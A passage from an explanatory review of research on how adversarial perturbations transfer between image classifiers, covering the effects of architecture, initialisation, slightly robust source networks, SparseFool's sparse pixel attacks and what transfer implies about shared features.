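| Initialisation | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Optimisation settings, such as learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training regime, such as data augmentation or supervision | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

Across all 69 architectures, the average score was 2.73, or about 15%. Changing the initialisation therefore reduces transfer much less than changing the architecture does, but it still stops about a third of perturbations from working. That third is a rough measure of what is specific to a training run at this budget, and it could come from differences in either features or weights.

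Some of the gap between 68% and 15% could come from how each network was trained rather than from its architecture. The researchers acknowledge that the 69 networks also differ in initialisation, optimisation settings and, to some extent, training regime. Changing the regime alone reduced transfer to between 26% and 31%.

To find out which design choices matter, Hwang and colleagues described each architecture by 13 components and fitted a statistical model that predicts similarity from which components differ between two networks. They shuffled one component at a time to see how much the predictions changed. The basic type of network (convolutional, transformer or a fully connected design such as MLP-Mixer) mattered most. The design of the first layer and the size of the input image mattered about as much as the activation function, the normalisation layers or the presence of attention.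 More efficient kinds of convolution made little difference.

The first layer sometimes affected how similar two networks were more than whether they used convolution or attention. When the researchers sorted the networks into ten groups by similarity, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T fell into the same group as the transformer Swin-T. Both begin by cutting the picture into patches 4 pixels wide. Another group contained ViT-S and networks without attention that also start with 16-pixel patches. This fits the earlier evidence that stride and patch size affect which fine patterns a network can distinguish.

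The importance of input size may be partly an artefact of resizing. Hwang and colleagues resized the perturbed images when two networks took different input sizes. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), an earlier comparison of 18 ImageNet networks, found that resizing alone can greatly reduce transfer.

Averaging the two directions of transfer also hides the difference between them. In the 2018 comparison, perturbations computed on VGG-16 transferred well to Inception-v2, but those computed on Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG networks. The number of features two networks share cannot explain this on its own, because it is the same in both directions. The networks may weight the shared features differently, or one may need a larger change before its prediction changes.

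More recent results from medical imaging show that transfer doesn't depend on convolution. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), perturbations computed on one vision transformer fooled others 91.1% to 93.4% of the time. Rates between convolutional networks ranged from 72% to 82.4% and depended more on the direction of transfer. These figures aren't comparable with those for ImageNet because the images and classes differ, but they don't suggest that transformers have less in common with one another than convolutional networks do.

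### Slightly robust source networks

Springer and colleagues gave each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures a random target class and computed targeted perturbations of up to 16/255 on ResNet-50s with different amounts of adversarial training. The table shows how often other networks then assigned the perturbed pictures to their target classes, which would happen by chance about 0.1% of the time. CLIP is a transformer-based model trained to match pictures with captions.

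| Network tested | Standard source | Source trained with an L2 budget of 0.1 | Source trained with an L2 budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| NASNetLarge | 60.3% | 81.6% | 58.3% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

A small amount of adversarial training made the perturbations transfer far better, even from a convolutional network to a transformer. The source model was only "slightly robust" relative to the perturbations used in the test. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 picture by 16/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 size of about 24, roughly 240 times the smaller training budget. The source could therefore still rely on many features that are non-robust at the test size.

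Springer and colleagues suggest that the features used by slightly robust networks overlap with those of every standard network they tested, while the features of different standard networks may not overlap much. They also suggest that with more adversarial training, a network uses fewer of the non-robust features that standard networks use, and transfer to those networks falls again.

Perturbations made on the slightly robust source network produced the target class on 78.8% of pictures for VGG-16 and 81.6% for NASNetLarge, so at least 60.4% must have worked on both (78.8 + 81.6 − 100). These two standard networks have different designs, but the same pattern leads both to the same class out of 1,000, so they clearly have a good deal in common. Perturbations from standard networks may transfer poorly because an attack exploits weak spots specific to the source network before it reaches the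 shared ones. Slight adversarial training may remove many of those specific weak spots.

The transfer rate also depends on the attack. Springer and colleagues measured targeted transfer rates of 9.6%, 15.2% and 40.0% between the same standard ResNet-50 and the same VGG-16, changing only the quantity that the attack optimised. The networks' features were the same in all three cases, so a low transfer rate for one attack does not show that two models have no shared vulnerabilities.

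In a second experiment, Springer and colleagues compared activations instead of answers. They perturbed one picture until the source network represented it like a different picture, then measured how similarly another network represented the two pictures. For ViT, the average cosine similarity was 0.07 with a standard source, 0.21 with sources trained at budgets of 0.25 or 0.5, and 0.09 with a source trained at a budget of 5. For CLIP, the average was already 0.53 with the standard source, even though targeted transfer from that source was only 0.4%. CLIP probably gives even unrelated pictures fairly similar activations, so these scores are useful for comparing sources but not the networks tested.

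*Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found that perturbations computed on adversarially trained models lowered other models' accuracy more than perturbations computed on standard models did. This held whether the two models were both convolutional networks, both vision transformers, or one of each.

These results do not show that the shared patterns are imperceptible. A change of 16/255 is two to four times what researchers usually allow for photographs, and Springer and colleagues did not ask people what they could see. Some of the shared patterns may be faint versions of visible things, like the outlines that Menn and colleagues found by averaging perturbations from many networks.

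### Changing a few pixels

*SparseFool* (Modas, 2019) changes a few pixels by large amounts, whereas most of the perturbations described so far change nearly every pixel slightly. It treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the image, then changes the colour values that matter most, one at a time, until the network's classification changes. On ImageNet, this required changing between 0.14% and 0.29% of the pixels.

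The table shows how often these perturbations changed other networks' answers on 4,000 pictures. The last column gives the result of setting randomly chosen colour values to their minimum or maximum.

| Network tested | Computed on VGG-16 | Computed on ResNet-101 | Computed on DenseNet-161 | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 100% | 25.3% | 28.2% | 18.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 10.8% | 100% | 17.5% | 13.2% |
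| DenseNet-161 | 8.2% | 12.1% | 100% | 14.5% |

Modas describes the perturbations as "mostly network dependent". The control seems to weaken the case for shared features further, because random changes did more damage than the transferred perturbation in three of the six comparisons between different networks. The comparison is inexact because the number of random changes matched the number SparseFool typically needed for the network under test, not the number in the transferred perturbation. SparseFool had to change more pixels for DenseNet-161 than for VGG-16, so the random control for DenseNet-161 was larger than the perturbations transferred to it from VGG-16.

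However, perturbations should be expected to transfer poorly when the method stops as soon as the first network's answer changes. Waseda and colleagues tested two other methods that look for the smallest change that alters a network's answer, including DeepFool, which SparseFool uses to find the boundary. The resulting perturbations hardly transferred between networks, and did not transfer even to a version of the source network from 20 epochs before the end of its training. Those two versions probably share nearly all their features, so a perturbation that barely crosses one network's boundary is a poor test of shared features.

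The location of the changed pixels suggests more overlap between networks than the transfer rates do. In ImageNet pictures of animals, the changed pixels clustered around important areas such as the head for all three networks, though their exact arrangement differed. On CIFAR-10, changes that made the network answer "deer" sometimes resembled antlers. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, argues that sparse perturbations involve different image features from small changes spread over the whole picture, because adversarial training against spread-out changes gives little protection against sparse ones. SparseFool's results are therefore weak evidence about whether networks share faint, widespread patterns.

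### What transfer implies about shared features

Convolutional networks tend to amplify certain waves, so perturbations could transfer between them even if the networks share no evidence about classes. This may account for part of untargeted transfer, but it doesn't explain why a VGG-16 predicts the same wrong class as a ResNet-18 so much more often than chance, or why perturbations transfer between transformers. Convolution may still affect which useful features two networks share. Perturbations from the standard ResNet-50 produced the target class on 15.3% to 77.9% of pictures for other convolutional networks, but on only 3.9% for ViT.

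Networks do not all use the same imperceptible features in the same way. If they did, nearly all adversarial perturbations would transfer between them, but the average transfer rate across 69 architectures was about 15%. Most tests also make transfer more likely by using networks trained on the same dataset. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* warns that this practice has probably led to overly optimistic estimates of transfer.

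The results best fit a partial overlap, in which networks share some features but weight them differently. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) estimated the overlap more directly. It found that the adversarial directions around an input span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant fraction of this space. The two models' decision boundaries were also close together in arbitrary directions as well as adversarial ones. Some transfer may therefore come from a general similarity between boundaries rather than from any particular feature.

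Partial overlap is hard to test because it can fit almost any transfer rate. A low rate could mean that the second network lacks the features or that it gives them little weight. Retraining only the second network's final layer to copy the first network's answers on ordinary pictures would help to separate these explanations. If targeted transfer then rose sharply, the second network already had the features but had given them little weight. If it stayed low, the earlier layers probably don't compute them. Park and colleagues ran a similar test with universal perturbations. If ordinary perturbations behave the same way, training runs of one design differ mainly in their weights, while different architectures differ in the features themselves.
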